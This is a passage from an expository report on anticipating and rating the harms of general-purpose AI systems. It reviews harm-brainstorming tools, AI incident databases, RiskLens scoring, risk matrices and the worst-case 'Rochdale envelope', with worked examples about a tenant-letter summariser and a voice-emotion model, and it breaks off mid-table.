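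ExploreGen covers an earlier step, generating the candidate uses. Herdel and colleagues had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition and sort them by their risk under the EU's AI Act. GPT-4 listed 138 uses and marked eight as unlikely, including finding diseased plants. Twelve developers and 13 compliance experts reviewed the uses, and a majority judged all of the other 130 realistic. The compliance experts found the list directly useful, but the developers were less sure what to do with it, because they usually receive a use that somebody else has chosen.

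This study compared ExploreGen with published research, not with people working unaided. The researchers found 75 uses of facial recognition in 97 articles, and ExploreGen's list covered 96 percent of them. They counted a match even when one description was much more general than the other, so the list covers topics better than particular situations. One of the three uses it missed was smart glasses that show the names and social media activity of people the wearer looks at.

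Farsight runs inside the tool where someone is writing prompts for a language model, and shows news reports of related AI incidents. It can also draw a tree that branches from the application to its uses, from each use to stakeholders, and from each stakeholder to harms. The prompt writer can edit, delete or add to any branch.

Its study had the strongest design of the three. Wang and colleagues first asked the 42 participants to list harms from an email summariser without help. Each participant then worked on a program that detects toxic language, with help from Farsight, a simpler version without the tree, or a written guide that combined a Microsoft worksheet with a published classification of harms. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

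On average, participants who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3 more. The average for those who had used the guide barely changed. The software's users had evidently learned something they could apply without it, at least a few minutes later. More of them now began with how people would use the product, and Farsight's users in particular thought more about indirect stakeholders and harms that lead to other harms.

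### Length and accuracy

Adding entries to a list doesn't make it a better prediction of what will happen. The Farsight study tested this most directly. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, judged how likely and how severe the harms participants listed were. The average ratings did not change significantly after participants used Farsight, even though their lists grew. The 28 participants who compared tools directly recorded about four more harms with Farsight or its simpler version than with the guide, again with no significant difference in the ratings.

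Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the harms stayed the same. Their data can't really establish this, because the raters hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. On a four-point scale, the three raters gave this a 1, a 3 and a 4 for likelihood, and the same spread for severity. With ratings this noisy, a real improvement or decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

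The evidence on the other tools covers the variety and plausibility of their results. Buçinca and colleagues checked that the answers made sense, and Herdel and colleagues checked that the uses were realistic, but neither group followed a real system to see which entries came true. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) had teams fill in existing assessment forms for either a general-purpose video chatbot or one adapted to interview job applicants. It concludes that such forms could help people imagine harms, but it does not show that they imagine the right ones.

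Long lists are also harder to use. One of the specialists who tried AHA! worried that the real work would become sorting through the harms to find the ones a team could act on. One developer felt overwhelmed by ExploreGen's 138 uses. A participant in the Farsight study said that people have an "empathy quota", and that warnings they can do nothing about might displace more useful work. A reviewer should therefore merge entries that have the same cause and need the same remedy, and should not report a list's length as a measure of its quality.

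### Suggestions that anchor the team

People who see a suggestion before thinking for themselves may stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Nanayakkara and colleagues left open the question of how much an early picture of the future determines the work that follows, and the later studies provide only indirect evidence.

In ExploreGen's evaluation, compliance experts saw the software's risk label and the reasons for it before giving their own verdicts. The majority verdict matched the label for 94.5 percent of the uses, yet the experts agreed only moderately with one another. Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may simply have accepted the label. To find out, they would have needed a second group of experts to judge the same uses without seeing the label.

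The Farsight study shows that a tool can influence people after they stop using it. In the last task, some participants kept using its categories and order of steps, which seem to have helped them. But if everyone in a company learns the same categories, they could all overlook the same harm. The researchers mainly compared the number of harms and their average ratings, which can't show whether different people's lists had become more alike.

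Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without AI help. Across ten workshops, 54 people considered either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donor kidneys. AI help improved the quality of the lists for the chatbot but made little difference for the kidney system. Govers and colleagues suspect that current AI is of limited use where deep expertise matters. That is plausible, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

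The quality measures included how unusual the ideas were, so the chatbot result is some reassurance that AI help need not make everyone think alike. But Govers and colleagues designed their AI help after five workshops with 28 people, and they recommend that it offer hints instead of answers in the early stages and start a conversation only when a team is stuck on one idea or has run out of ideas. So a reviewer who hands out a finished list at the start of a meeting can't rely on their result.

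Other researchers have reached similar views. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues kept AI out of their toolkit's reflective exercises. Buçinca and colleagues recommend AHA! mainly as a second check after a team has thought for itself, although some of the specialists they interviewed thought beginners needed it as a starting point. Jung and colleagues had participants write their ratings alone before discussing them, which also guards against anchoring on a senior colleague's view.

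The safest order is for each person to list harms alone, then for the team to combine the lists, and only then to consult a language model. If the reviewer keeps the first lists, the team can later tell which entries came from the model. A team with no experience may need an example to start, and it can take one from a different product.

### Imagined and consulted stakeholders

All of these methods can produce a convincing account of someone nobody has met. *ECHO* (2025) argues that language models alone cannot capture stakeholders' lived experience, and suggests adding evaluations by members of the public, but this helps only if those people know the situation. The workers who completed AHA!'s stories had probably applied for jobs, but few are likely to have moderated a social network. When asked whether an AI system had ever affected them badly, only 15 percent of those who answered thought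 one had.

The other studies also relied on professionals rather than people recruited from the affected groups. ExploreGen's reviewers were developers and compliance experts. Wang and colleagues used AI researchers and practitioners as raters because time and money were short, and say that people from the affected communities would ideally take part. The participants in Jung and colleagues' workshops included designers, data scientists and business strategists, but nobody took part as a teacher or a pupil. These studies can show that a method prompts professionals to think of other people, but not that those people would recognise themselves in the list.

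Developers often describe affected people too vaguely for anyone to find and consult them. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers about AI agents meant to benefit society and found that 73 percent named no place where the system would work, and only a quarter reported any deployment or small test. The survey classified papers mainly from their titles and abstracts, so some may name a place in the full text.

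A candidate use helps the reviewer decide whom to consult. Nobody can yet identify the tenants whose letters the model will summarise, but many tenants write to housing associations now, so the reviewer can talk to a tenants' group, a few repairs officers and an advice charity. The reviewer should first ask about what already happens, such as what people put in their letters and which requests go unanswered. Tenants can answer those questions from experience, but they would be guessing about a hypothetical AI system. The reviewer can then show them an empty table and ask who should be in it, before showing them the team's version.

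Representatives also have gaps in their knowledge. An advice charity, for example, knows less about tenants who gave up than about those who asked for help. The reviewer should therefore record in each row of the table whether the team imagined that person's view, heard it from a representative or heard it from someone in that position. Tenants who take part now cannot consent for those affected by a later product, so anyone who adopts the system still has to consult their own tenants.

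A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for the reviewer to consult affected people about each one. The reviewer can consult people about the few uses where their answers are most likely to change the recommendation, and mark the rest as imagined. If there is no suitable group to consult yet, the effect on the people affected remains an open question, and the reviewer should say whom the developer must ask once it has chosen a use.

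### When to stop

No reviewer can list every use, affected person and harm. Herdel and colleagues call comprehensive coverage "practically unattainable" even for the uses of a single technology, because each use can occur in so many places and affect so many people. For each main capability, the list should include at least a welcome use, a high-stakes use and a misuse. The reviewer should identify at least one indirect stakeholder for each of these and consider what happens when the system works as intended.

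After that, the reviewer can stop when two rounds in a row add nothing that would change the review. An entry changes the review if it adds a new group of people, a new kind of harm or wrong, or a safeguard or assumption that nobody had written down. At least one person from outside the project should join the second round, since colleagues with similar backgrounds tend to run out of ideas at the same point.

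A team can also run out of suggestions because it is stuck, and that is a good time to ask a language model for hints. If the hints only repeat what is already on the list, the team has another reason to stop adding to it. If time runs out first, the reviewer should record which uses nobody has traced.

If the summariser leaves a faulty boiler out of its summary of a letter, that example adds little to the one about the mould, because having somebody read every letter in full would deal with both. A landlord who summarises years of letters to find out which tenants complain most, and then declines to renew their leases, should be listed separately, because the remedy is to limit what the landlord may do with the letters. A more accurate model would make this problem worse.

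## Checking the list against harms that have occurred

A team's list of harms includes only those that somebody thought of. To find harms the team missed, the reviewer can compare the list with public databases of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm.

Researchers mostly use three collections of AI incidents. Contributors send press reports to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors review them. People also submit and review the entries in AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news stories automatically. *Whose Risks Count?* merges the three and counts 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

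The reviewer should add any incident that could happen again with the new system and isn't already on the list. Entries that match no incident should stay, because the databases are far from complete.

### What developers and researchers name

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers name, the risks that researchers name and the harms that have occurred. The risks that developers name come from model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing website Hugging Face. In July 2024 the site had about 461,000 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85 percent of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. Many of the rest were copies. Removing duplicates left 2,672 cards with unique risk sections, which yielded 2,863 distinct risks.

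They compared the developers' risks with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects what researchers have written, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used a language model to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories, and checked samples of its work. The table merges the two largest categories, bias and system failures. The researchers' share for that row is the total minus the shares in the other rows.

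| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

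Developers worry mostly about bias and faults, which account for half of the incidents. Researchers focus far more on harms such as inequality, which rarely appear among them. Rao and colleagues think this focus is justified because such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace.

Malicious use makes up a smaller share of each group's list than of the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15 percent of the incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour, which researchers find hard to anticipate and developers find even harder. For example, one developer listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk of a model that makes videos, which describes what the model produces but not how people could misuse it. Scammers have used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada, but readers of the card would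 have to think of that possibility themselves.

Companies may also leave fraud out because the losses fall on other people. *Whose Risks Count?* examines 1,901 incidents in which the company involved had filed risk warnings with the US securities regulator both before and after the incident. In half of the cases, neither filing mentioned that type of risk. The filings covered 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to sources of public information. They missed 42 percent of fraud cases. Most of those cases involved misuse by users or outsiders, such as deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and the victims bore the loss. These filings are written for investors, so an omission doesn't prove that the company failed to foresee the harm. A reviewer who relies on a developer's own list should therefore ask who would bear each loss, and look hardest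 for harms that would cost the developer nothing.

The percentages from Rao and colleagues measure emphasis, so a low share for a harm doesn't mean that a given list omits it. A developer who names ten kinds of bias and one kind of fraud has still named fraud, despite its low share. The developers' column is also based on all 37,401 mentions of risks, including copies, so a paragraph that hundreds of people pasted into their cards counts hundreds of times. The reviewer should therefore check whether the team has listed fraud and specified who would deceive whom, and how.

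### Harm to people who never used the system

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read reports of 499 incidents and recorded who was harmed, how, and what went wrong. In most incidents, the people harmed had not interacted with the system. The most common harms were to people's autonomy, largely through impersonation, and in all but one case they affected someone other than the user. Criminals defrauded companies by faking their executives' voices or faces. Magazine editors received so many poor AI-written stories that some closed online submissions.

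Problems in how people used the systems were recorded as a cause of harm 301 times, and 198 of those were malicious use. Problems in development and evaluation were recorded 118 times, including 56 cases in which a model presented false information as fact. Such false information was the most frequent cause of harm to people who interacted with a system, so a developer who tests only the accuracy of a system's answers mostly protects its users.

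For the model that summarises tenants' letters, a list of expected users would contain the repairs officers and perhaps their managers, but no tenants, relatives or neighbours. The incidents suggest questions that would identify the people it leaves out. Who appears in the output or is named in it? Who receives it, perhaps without knowing that a machine produced it? Who has to cope if somebody produces ten thousand outputs? If the developer later lets the model write letters as well, the answer to the last question would include the staff of every office that accepts letters.

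The proportions depend on which incidents the researchers include. Li and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which most of the people harmed were using the system and most of the harm was not malicious. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents but kept only 68 documented text conversations with chatbots, and considered the harm to the organisation running the chatbot. From that viewpoint, flaws in the model caused 76 percent of the incidents and intentional abuse 15 percent, and the most common harm was damage to the organisation's reputation. The collection excludes cases such as a deepfake video sent to a stranger, because they aren't conversations with a chatbot.

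The reviewer should look for incidents involving output similar to the proposed system's. In Li and colleagues' data, malicious use was the most common failure for systems that produce images, audio or video, while false information was common for those that produce text.

### How RiskLens ranks incidents

Reviewers cannot read thousands of incident reports for every review. Farsight finds news reports whose text resembles what a developer is writing, but cases with similar descriptions may differ in important ways, and a useful precedent may come from another industry. *RiskLens* presents a system of the same name that compares product features as well as text.

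1. **Describe the product.** The language model GPT-4o reads a description and picks one value from a fixed list for each of eight features. Two are technical: the type of technology and the class of model. Three concern operation: the application domain, the deployment setting and the scale. The other three are the target users, how they interact with the product, and the type of output.
2. **Score each incident.** The incidents have the same eight features. A feature counts as 1 if the product and the incident have the same value, and as 0 if they differ. The system multiplies each by a weight, adds a weighted measure of how similar the two descriptions are, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
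3. **Explain the best matches.** The user sees the five incidents with the highest scores. A language model explains why each might apply, imagines a similar failure in the new product and suggests remedies.

The formula for the second step is

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉t + b)

where each m is a match (1 or 0), t is the similarity of the texts, each β is a weight and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

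Suppose a reviewer scores two invented incidents against the housing association's summariser. In the first, a council used a language model to summarise letters from people claiming benefits, and the summary left out a disability. In the second, a criminal used a chatbot to write phishing emails. The weights below are the published ones, but the matches are illustrative.

| Feature | Weight | Benefits letters | Phishing emails |
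|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | match | match |
| Model class | 0.632 | match | match |
| Application domain | 1.058 | no match | no match |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | match | no match |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | match | no match |
| Target users | 0.650 | match | no match |
| Interaction | 0.489 | match | match |
| Output type | 0.762 | match | no match |
| Total | | 5.51 | 2.30 |

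This example assumes a text similarity of 0.4 for both incidents. Text similarity has a weight of 0.503, so it adds 0.20 to each total. The paper doesn't give the constant's value, so the example uses an arbitrary −3. The benefits incident then has a total of 5.51 + 0.20 − 3 = 2.71 and a score of 0.94. The phishing incident has a total of −0.50 and a score of 0.38. The benefits incident ranks first, although it happened in a different field.

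Now suppose nobody has chosen a use, and the reviewer knows only the two technical features. Both incidents match on these, which adds 1.178 + 0.632 = 1.81 to each total. If every unknown feature counts as 0 and the text similarity stays the same, each total is 1.81 + 0.20 − 3 = −0.99, and each score is 0.27, so the formula no longer distinguishes the incidents. The scores fell only because information is missing, so a low score here is not evidence that the system is safe.

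RiskLens requires GPT-4o to assign a value to every feature, so it will probably fill in whatever a vague description leaves out. The user would then see a ranking that looks certain but is based partly on made-up details. A reviewer can avoid this by writing a separate description for each candidate use and comparing the results. An incident that ranks highly for several uses deserves attention before anyone chooses between them.

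### What the RiskLens tests measured

The weights were trained on 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. GPT-4o rated each pair from 1 to 5 on logical coherence, factual accuracy, contextual relevance, match of application domain, practical implementability and exploitability. To get a label for each pair, the researchers averaged the six ratings, subtracted 1 and divided by 4. For example, ratings of 5, 4, 4, 2, 3 and 3 average 3.5 and give a label of 0.625. Training adjusted the weights to bring the scores as close as possible to these labels.

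A score therefore predicts how relevant GPT-4o would rate the incident, not how likely the product is to cause a similar harm. The large weight on application domain is unsurprising, since GPT-4o had rated the match of domain directly. When the researchers used only the technology type and the text to predict GPT-4o's ratings, the average squared error was more than twice that of the full model.

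*RiskLens* tests its ranking against a simpler method that uses only text similarity, comparing each method's top five incidents for 50 products not used in training. GPT-4o, which wasn't told which method had produced which incident, preferred RiskLens's choice in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2 percent. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a report about researchers using ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, which might prompt a developer to think about fraud. The simpler method found a report about Amazon's Alexa suggesting a dangerous physical challenge.

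GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so RiskLens may have won partly by learning GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and a second checked the verdicts, which matched GPT-4o's in 86 percent of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but both researchers had worked on the system.

The researchers later repeated the test on 150 products from November 2024 to June 2026, without retraining the model. GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's first choice for 128 of them, or 85.3 percent. The ranking evidently kept its advantage over the simpler method, even though autonomous agents had risen from 1 percent of the collection to 18 percent. But the later products were new, and nobody tracked what harm they did. To test prediction, researchers would have to rank incidents for a product at its launch and later compare the top five with what went wrong.

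Twenty-one graduate students and researchers who had worked with AI also tried the system. In a single session, each drew a diagram of how they would assess a product, used RiskLens and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all eleven measures, including completeness and confidence. One said that reading the incidents made it easier to defend a judgement that had been "just like a gut feeling". But nobody else rated the plans, and because there was no control group, any improvement may have come from spending longer on them.

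The participants' objections were at least as useful as their ratings. One pointed out that an incident about missing consent wouldn't apply to a company that had already obtained it. Others wanted the system to account for vulnerable groups, national laws and existing safeguards. The researchers added 13 features in response, and GPT-4o rated the new version above the simpler method in 91.4 percent of comparisons. They also changed the judging criteria, so this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier one.

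A reviewer can apply the participants' point without any software. For each incident, the reviewer can write down what allowed the failure, then check whether the same condition would hold in the candidate use. In the benefits case, the condition might be that officials decided claims without opening the letters. If the housing association requires its officers to read each letter, the incident is a good reason to keep that rule.

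### Gaps in the incident databases

The databases depend on press coverage, so they mostly contain sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A company that finds a fault privately has little reason to publish it. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the authorities don't have to publish the reports.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show that the number of recorded incidents can be far lower than the number that occurred. They asked how often chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use, they estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025. The estimates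 are rough because they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

Over the same period, the estimated number of conversations in which people sought this support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from about 60 percent to a third, even though the number of bad responses grew. Incident counts depend on how often a system does harm, how many people use it and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Public interest in AI can raise the counts, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that they may later be too low because news outlets stop covering familiar failures.

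Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that growing dependence on a system rarely produces an event anyone could report. The study also includes no accounts from children themselves. A child who gradually starts to prefer a talking toy to her friends would probably never appear in a database, and neither would an office worker who slowly loses the ability to write without help. Users may suffer many such harms, so Li and colleagues' data probably understate the harm to them.

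An undeployed system has no record of harming customers. If few care homes have humanoid robots, an absence of accidents there is no evidence that the robots are safe. The same problem arises when a review succeeds. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so no database can show how the model would have affected its users. If a team removes a dangerous feature before launch, there will also be no record of the harm this prevented, and a later team might conclude that the feature was never a problem.

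The databases are also slow to reflect new capabilities. Security weaknesses in AI systems accounted for about 1 percent of the incidents that Rao and colleagues collected up to January 2025. *RiskNet* (2026), a later collection drawn from news reports, puts the figure at 9 percent. The two collections used different sources, which may explain part of the gap, but a reviewer who had relied on the earlier figure would have given these weaknesses little attention.

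Security experts can sometimes see a weakness before anyone exploits it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a well-known expert ranking of security risks with reported incidents and finds only weak agreement. This doesn't show which of the two better predicts future attacks. For a new capability, the reviewer should rely on capability tests and expert judgement, and record the date of the last incident search so that someone can repeat it once people have started using the capability.

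## Rating risks when the setting is unknown

Some harms will be trivial and others could kill someone, so a reviewer has to rate them before deciding what to do. Safety engineers usually multiply the probability of each hazard by its severity, as Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Khlaaf thinks the assessment needs a defined setting. Just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and never a "generic" vehicle, Khlaaf wants a general-purpose model assessed separately for each intended use. A reviewer can do this once the intended uses are decided, but until then needs a way to rate harms without inventing a setting.

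### Why a single score fails

Suppose a developer has built a model that estimates people's emotions from their voices. A therapy service might use it to alert therapists when a client seems to be getting worse, or a crisis helpline might use it to decide whose call to answer first. Nobody has chosen either use, but the developer's manager wants a risk score from 1 to 25.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites Kaplan and Garrick's standard definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The score combines only likelihood and consequences, which can cause problems when raters have different scenarios in mind. One rater may imagine the model misreading a despairing client, whose therapist might find out a week late. Another may imagine it misreading a despairing caller, whose call might go unanswered. The average of their scores would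 not accurately describe the risk in either setting.

The probability also depends on what the reviewer counts as the event. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year is much higher. Suppose the voice model seriously harms one person in 10,000, whether it is used in a therapy service or on a helpline. The risk per person is the same, but over a year, a therapy service with 2,000 clients has about an 18 percent chance of at least one serious harm, if the cases are independent, while a helpline with 500,000 callers can expect about 50 serious harms. A developer who wants a low score can pick the definition that produces one, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking".

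Multiplying probability by severity can also make a catastrophe look minor. A one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths gets the same score as a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death. Gasiola and colleagues describe extreme but unlikely harms as a blind spot of this approach.

Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity with green, amber and red cells. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than one in ten. Suppose a matrix treats probabilities under 10 percent as low and those from 10 to 50 percent as medium, and has a single severity band for anything that would hurt 10 to 100 people. A 9 percent chance of hurting 90 people could then be green and an 11 percent chance of hurting 11 people amber, even though the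 first would hurt about eight people on average and the second about one. Cox also found that matrices can be "worse than useless" if frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

When the setting is unknown, the colours in a risk matrix don't show how much evidence is behind each rating. A typical matrix has no cell for "nobody knows", so the team has to choose a colour even when it can't judge the risk. An amber cell based on five years of records looks the same as one based on a guess about a future customer. If a voice model would be rated green for a therapy service and red for a helpline, a team that compromises on amber hides its most useful finding, which is that the risk depends on the setting.

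### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

*Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) classifies gaps in knowledge by whether people can say what might happen and whether they can say how probable it is.

| | Possible outcomes are clear | Possible outcomes are disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities are clear** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities are not clear** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

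**Risk**, in this narrow sense, means that people have a sound basis for judging both how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. A postal service that has used a model to read addresses for years knows how many parcels go astray and what each one costs. Stirling accepts conventional risk assessment for such familiar systems. But *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that even the best-understood risks of AI systems vary with context. If the postal service expanded into a country with a different script, its records would be a poor guide to how many parcels would go astray there.

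**Uncertainty** means that people know what could happen but have no sound basis for estimating how likely it is. The helpline's managers know that the voice model might miss a suicidal caller, but they have no records of how often it would.

**Ambiguity** means that people disagree about the outcomes themselves, including how to define, measure or value them. They may disagree even about something that has already happened. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed a test in which a language model ranked equally qualified CVs, comparing how often white men and Black men reached the top 50. A common rule of thumb treats a selection as discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the other's. The model broke this rule in 55 percent of cases. When Wilson and colleagues used a threshold of two thirds,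 which they derived from a test of statistical significance, the model fell below it in 21 percent of cases.

The rankings were identical both times. Resampling the data moved each figure by little more than one percentage point, so collecting more CVs would not close the gap. Wilson and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a lack of knowledge that research might reduce. That may be partly true, but Stirling's category fits better because two people who know all the same facts could still disagree about how much inequality is unfair.

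**Ignorance** means that people can't fully describe either the outcomes or their probabilities. Stirling's examples include the damage to the ozone layer and BSE ("mad cow disease"). In those cases, the way the harm came about surprised regulators, so they had not only underestimated a probability. OpenAI's staff had a smaller surprise of this kind when a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that its tests had missed. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the most advanced AI presents this problem in general, because nobody can conceive of all the relevant events.

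Stirling stresses that the four conditions usually occur together, so it is better to classify each harm than the whole system. For the voice model, a missed suicidal caller is a case of uncertainty. Having software monitor a client's moods is a case of ambiguity, because some clients would find it reassuring and others degrading. The reviewer can't list the harms that fall under ignorance, but can recommend starting small and having a way to withdraw the system.

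### Ranges in place of single numbers

If nobody can justify a single probability, the assessor can give a range. Wilson and colleagues suggest saying, for instance, that a model has a 25 to 50 percent chance of producing inaccurate information, instead of a 40 percent chance. This range means that, on the available evidence, the assessor believes inaccurate information is at least as likely as getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

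Wilson and colleagues also want assessors to state whether the knowledge behind a range is strong, moderate or weak. These practices are not yet common. In the studies of hiring tools they reviewed, 21 of 28 sets of results gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary.

The top of the range matters most when a test has found no harm. Gasiola and colleagues note that an assessor who relies only on observed frequencies would assign zero probability to an event that has never occurred, which rewards developers for collecting little data. Suppose 1 percent of the voice model's errors lead to serious harm. A trial in which the model made 100 errors would have a 37 percent chance of showing no serious harm. The reviewer should therefore ask how high the true rate of serious harm could be even though the trial found none.

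People disagree about whether to give any probability when the evidence is poor. Stirling thinks that forcing uncertainty into a single figure is unscientific and often serves powerful interests. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises the opposing argument of the philosopher Dominic Roser, that decision-makers almost always have some probability to work with and should use the best one they have, even if it is poor. Giving a wide range partly satisfies both views, because the reviewer uses the weak evidence and readers can see that it is weak.

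A range is less suitable when the definition of a harm is ambiguous. Wilson and colleagues combine the results from their two thresholds for discrimination into one range, a chance of harm between about 20 and 57 percent. A reader might take the midpoint, about 38 percent, as the best estimate, but it doesn't correspond to either definition. Reporting each figure with its threshold is clearer.

### Severity, scale and reversibility

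A reviewer who can't give even a rough range for probability can leave it out and rate each harm by how bad it would be for one person, how many people it could affect, and whether anyone could undo it. Gasiola and colleagues describe a related "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator assesses severity first and spends money on estimating probability only for harms that are severe enough. They argue that the EU's AI Act implies this order.

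The severity of a harm has no natural unit. An EU court awarded one man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data, but few people would try to put a price on freedom of expression. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms against one another instead. The reviewer only has to decide that a leaked therapy recording is worse than a wrong mood label, not how many wrong labels would be as bad as one leak.

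For the voice model, a wrong label that a therapist corrects the next day is a mild and reversible harm. A leaked recording is severe and irreversible, because an employer who hears it can't be made to forget it. If the model misses a suicidal caller, that person could die. Scale can change how risks rank, since a small harm to hundreds of thousands of people may deserve more attention than a moderate harm to three. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts, each of which might affect a user's mental health only slightly.

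Ranking harms by severity alone helps the reviewer decide what to investigate first, but it is a poor basis for a final decision because it places a far-fetched disaster above a likely injury. The reviewer should rate a harm only if the team has written a plausible account of how the system would cause it.

### Marginal risk

Assessors can also avoid estimating an absolute probability by rating only the marginal risk, which is the harm the system would add to what existing tools allow. *AI safety is not a model property* points out that this comparison accounts for existing defences. A thief can already summarise stolen emails with any free chatbot, so another summariser adds almost nothing to that danger.

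Comparing a system with the tools people already have works well for misuse by the public, because the reviewer can find out what those tools are. The comparison is harder for an intended use, because it depends on a setting that isn't yet known. For example, the voice model may add little for a therapist who has listened to a client for an hour, but on a helpline that answers calls in order of arrival, it might save lives or cause deaths.

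The reviewer should also use the same baseline date for every comparison. If each new model adds 5 percent to the harm its predecessor made possible, no single release looks important, but ten releases add 63 percent. A low marginal risk also doesn't excuse a wrong. For example, secretly recording clients doesn't become more acceptable because another company already does it.

### The worst-case envelope

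Planners in England and Wales often have to assess a building project before its design is final. A company that wants to build an offshore wind farm may not know which turbines it will buy until it has permission. It can still set limits, such as a maximum number of turbines and a maximum height for the blade tips, and assess the effects of the worst design those limits allow. Planners call this the "Rochdale envelope", after court cases in 1999 and 2000 about a proposed business park in Rochdale.

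The Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (2018) sets out the conditions for this flexibility. The developer has to define the limits clearly, explain why it needs the flexibility and assess the combination that would do the most damage, including effects that become significant only together. The permission must not allow anything outside the limits. The judge in the 2000 case warned that flexibility doesn't excuse inadequate descriptions, and that an authority can demand more detail or refuse consent.

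The Planning Inspectorate withdrew this note on 27 July 2026 and replaced it with new advice. According to *More updates to PINS' advice*, by the law firm TLT, the new advice keeps the envelope but has stricter wording on how much flexibility a developer may seek. TLT worries that officials could read related advice so strictly that they undermine the envelope's purpose.

By analogy, the voice model's developer could promise to serve at most 3,000 adults a year, all of them in therapy, to have a therapist check every alert before anyone acts on it, and to delete recordings within a day. The reviewer would then assess the model at those limits.

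The analogy is weaker for software. Wind turbines can't be made taller quickly, but a developer can raise a usage limit in minutes, and a customer can connect the model to a tool that nobody assessed. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download can't enforce any limit. An envelope is therefore useful only for limits the developer can keep control of, for example by running the model on its own servers.

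The worst case is also harder to find. The tallest turbine will usually spoil the view most, but the worst version of a model isn't always at an extreme. Staff would soon ignore a voice model that was wrong half the time. If it were right 95 percent of the time, they might stop listening for themselves and miss the remaining errors. The reviewer should therefore test some cases inside the limits too.

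Unlike a planning authority, which knows the site and can find out who lives nearby, a reviewer of a general-purpose model may not know where the model will be used or whom it will affect. The envelope therefore has to limit the kinds of setting and the people affected as well as the technical design.

### A worked example: reading emotions from voices

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the reviewer and the developer agree, before seeing any results, on a limit of 10 serious harms a year. Tests then suggest that the voice model misreads 10 to 30 percent of people, and experts estimate that 0.1 to 1 percent of these errors lead to serious harm.

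For the therapy service, the low estimate is 2,000 × 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.2 serious harms a year, and the high estimate is 2,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 6. The table gives the results for both uses, and for a use that the developer caps at 3,000 people.

| | Therapy service | Crisis helpline | Capped use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per year | 2,000 | 500,000 | 3,000 |
| People misread | 200 to 600 | 50,000 to 150,000 | 300 to 900 |
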